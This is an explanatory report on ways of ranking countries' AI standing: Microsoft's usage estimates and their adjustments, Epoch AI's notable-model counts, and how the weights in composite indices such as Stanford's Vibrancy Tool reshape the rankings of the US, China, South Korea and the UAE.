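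In some countries, particularly in Europe, most people opt out of sharing their data. Where the opt-in rate is below the world average, Microsoft mixes the country's figure with the world's, giving the world figure more weight the fewer people opt in. This probably understates use in countries where many people use AI but few share their data.

To adjust for computer access, Microsoft estimates the number of computers and tablets per working-age person, then converts it to a scale on which the country with the fewest scores 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile scores 1. The floor of 0.1 keeps the estimate for a very poor country from falling to nearly zero.

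For phones, Microsoft assumes that people divide their AI use between phone and computer as they divide their web browsing. It then adds phone users to computer users and subtracts an estimate of those who are both. Here is an invented country where the opt-in rate is half the world average and the raw world figure is 20%:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Windows users seen using AI | | 40% |
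| Mix with the world figure | 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% | 30% |
| Adjust for computers (0.7 on the scale) | 30% × 0.7 | 21% |
| Estimate phone users (1.2 times as much phone traffic) | 21% × 1.2 | 25.2% |
| Combine, minus the overlap | 21% + 25.2% − (21% × 25.2%) | 40.9% |

The last step assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues accept that the true overlap is probably larger, and they expect the method to overestimate slightly. In this example, though, the error could be large. If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the estimate would be 25.2% instead of 40.9%.

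User counts from South Korea offer a rough check on Microsoft's estimates. ChatGPT alone had 23.45 million monthly users there in April 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily, or about 45% of the population of roughly 52 million. Microsoft estimates that about 41% of working-age people there use any AI product, even though this group uses AI more than children and pensioners do. Either the ChatGPT count includes duplicates or Microsoft's estimate is several points too low. At 49%, South Korea would have ranked close to the top five instead of 12th.

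### What Microsoft can and can't see

Microsoft's estimates of AI use only partly capture use on Apple devices, and the company lacks solid data for Russia, Iran and China, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*. Microsoft gives countries with too little data their region's average, so several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical scores. The measure also leaves out AI built into other software, such as office programs and company systems, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). Airbnb's guests talk to a Qwen model without visiting an AI site, so those conversations would not count.

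Microsoft has a commercial interest in the results. It sells Copilot, rents out the computers that other companies' AI runs on, and benefits when governments worry about low adoption. In November 2025 it announced a $15 billion AI investment in the UAE, including $1.5 billion in the state-backed company G42, according to the Greek broadcaster Skai. The UAE tops Microsoft's ranking. These interests don't show that the figures are wrong, and Microsoft has published its method and country results. But outsiders don't have the Windows records, so they can't repeat the calculation.

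The ranking is more reliable for large gaps than for individual places. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the United States ranked 21st in the first quarter of 2026 with 31.3%, followed by Denmark (31.2%), Germany (31.1%) and Poland (31.0%). Microsoft said the United States, up from 24th, was finally starting to move up the rankings. But only 0.4 percentage points separated 20th place from 24th at the end of 2025, so the rise could easily be noise.

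### Four countries on three lists

The UAE and South Korea do well on use, while the United States and China do much better on production. The shares in the last column are for the second quarter of 2026, except China's, which is for the first.

| Country | Best model's lag, late 2025 | Data centres | People using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 months | 53.7 GW | 33.0% (21st) |
| China | 5.3 months | 31.9 GW | 16.4% |
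| South Korea | 5.9 months | Part of the other 14 GW | About 40.6% (12th) |
| UAE | No model in the top 200 | Part of the other 14 GW | 73.3% (1st) |

Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* gives the American figure for use. South Korea's figure, 40.6%, is its first-quarter 37.1% plus the 3.5-point rise that The Korea Times reports.

The United States is first on both production lists, but 20 countries have a larger share of people using AI. The countries where the largest shares of people use American companies' AI are much smaller. Income explains part of the ranking by use. Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between countries' ranks on use and on income per person, where 1 would mean identical orders. But use is lower in the United States and Denmark than their incomes predict.

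China's 16.4% was slightly below the world average of 17.8%, which seems low for a country with so many AI companies. It's also the least reliable figure in the table, because Microsoft sees so little of what people in China do. If it is right, about 160 million of China's roughly 980 million people aged 15 to 64 are users, compared with about 70 million users in the United States. A ranking by share favours small, rich countries, and a company looking for the most customers would rank them by number of users instead.

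South Korea's share rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to about 40.6% a year later, one of the fastest increases anywhere. Microsoft links about five points of this to ChatGPT, whose use surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, a model much better in Korean than its predecessors. An American company's progress therefore helped raise South Korea's ranking among users, while the homegrown models the Korean government was funding contributed little. Models' weakness in some languages may be slowing adoption elsewhere. Waters reports that countries where most people speak a language with little online text use AI less, even after allowing for income and internet access.

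The UAE led Singapore by only 0.8 points in the first half of 2025 and by 9 points a year later. Singapore had no model in the top 200 either. Microsoft cites both as proof that good access, education and policy can spread AI quickly without frontier models or large data centres at home. The UAE has since welcomed American investment in data centres, so it should rise on the second list. An American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi would count toward the UAE's gigawatts, even though the US government could still restrict what the company does there.

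The third list counts use of AI models regardless of where they come from, so the use it records doesn't always make a country dependent on the United States. A student in Dubai counts the same whether using ChatGPT, DeepSeek or the UAE's own K2-Think. The list also doesn't measure how much people rely on AI, so someone who asked for one recipe in June counts as much as a programmer who works with Claude all day.

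In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, against 16.2% in the Global South. The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points in a year. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) also reports that people in the North mostly use AI to find information and recommendations, while learning and gaining new skills stand out as uses in the South.

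### Counting notable models

A more common way to rank producers is to count their models. Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models. A model can qualify by beating the previous best result on a recognised test, collecting more than 1,000 academic citations, being widely used or clearly historically important, or costing more than $1 million to train.

The cost threshold is low. Renting chips to pre-train SK Telecom's A.X K1 would have cost several times that amount, so it could qualify on cost alone, as could many other models far from the frontier. EngGPT2, at €500,000, would have to meet another criterion. The citation criterion favours older models because new ones need time to collect 1,000 citations, so the number of models counted for a given year tends to grow after that year ends.

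Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, takes its national counts from Epoch AI's list:

| Year of release | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (2024 edition) | 61 | 15 | 21 (EU only) |
| 2024 (2025 edition) | 40 | 15 | 3 |

The table is not a good measure of ability, since it would imply that the United States lost a third of its capability in 2024, a year when its models improved a great deal. The European fall is also too steep to reflect a change in skill. Probably fewer models met the criteria, or Epoch AI had not yet added some of them. A change from one edition to the next is therefore weak evidence of a change in capability.

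The AI Index credits a model to a country if at least one of the model's authors belongs to an institution based there. A model by a French university and an American company therefore counts once for each country, so national totals can add up to more than the number of models. Epoch AI also assigns models by the developer's country, but has a separate label for multinational organisations. Neither method accounts for the nationality of staff or investors, or the location of the chips.

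Counting also hides quality, because each model adds one whether it leads the world or narrowly passed the cost test. In 2024 South Korea had one notable model, LG's, against China's 15. Less than a year later, Microsoft's list put the two countries' best models 18 days apart. The count shows that far more Chinese laboratories were producing notable models, while the lag shows that South Korea's best was nearly as good. By 2026 all four models in South Korea's contest were on Epoch AI's list, so its count had risen quickly too, partly because the state was paying several teams to do the same job.

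### One score for everything

Some organisations combine many measures into a single score. The November 2024 version of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool scored 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, including research, the economy, education, infrastructure and public opinion. The United States came first with about 70 points out of 100, China second with 40 and the United Kingdom third with 27. The UAE was fifth, ahead of France and South Korea, both of which trained stronger models. Visitors to the website can reorder the ranking by changing the indicators' weights.

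A small example with Microsoft's three lists shows how much the weights can affect a ranking. Each country gets three scores from 0 to 100. On models, a country with no lag gets 100, and one that trails by 12 months or has no model in the top 200 gets 0. On data centres and use, the leader gets 100 and the others get a proportional share. The example assumes that South Korea and the UAE each have 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity, which gives each of them 2 points on that score.

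| Country | Models | Data centres | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 | 45 |
| China | 56 | 59 | 22 |
| South Korea | 51 | 2 | 55 |
| UAE | 0 | 2 | 100 |

Three sets of weights, given in the order models, data centres and use, produce these totals:

| Country | Equal weights | 60%, 30%, 10% | 20%, 10%, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 82 | 95 | 62 |
| China | 46 | 54 | 33 |
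| South Korea | 36 | 37 | 49 |
| UAE | 34 | 11 | 70 |

The columns use the same data for the four countries and differ only in their weights. The UAE ranks a distant last when models get most of the weight, but when use gets most of it, the UAE ranks first and China last.

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on the choice of scales. If the score for models reached zero at a lag of six months instead of 12 months, China's score would fall from 56 to 12 and South Korea's from 51 to 2. With equal weights, this change alone would put the UAE second, ahead of China.
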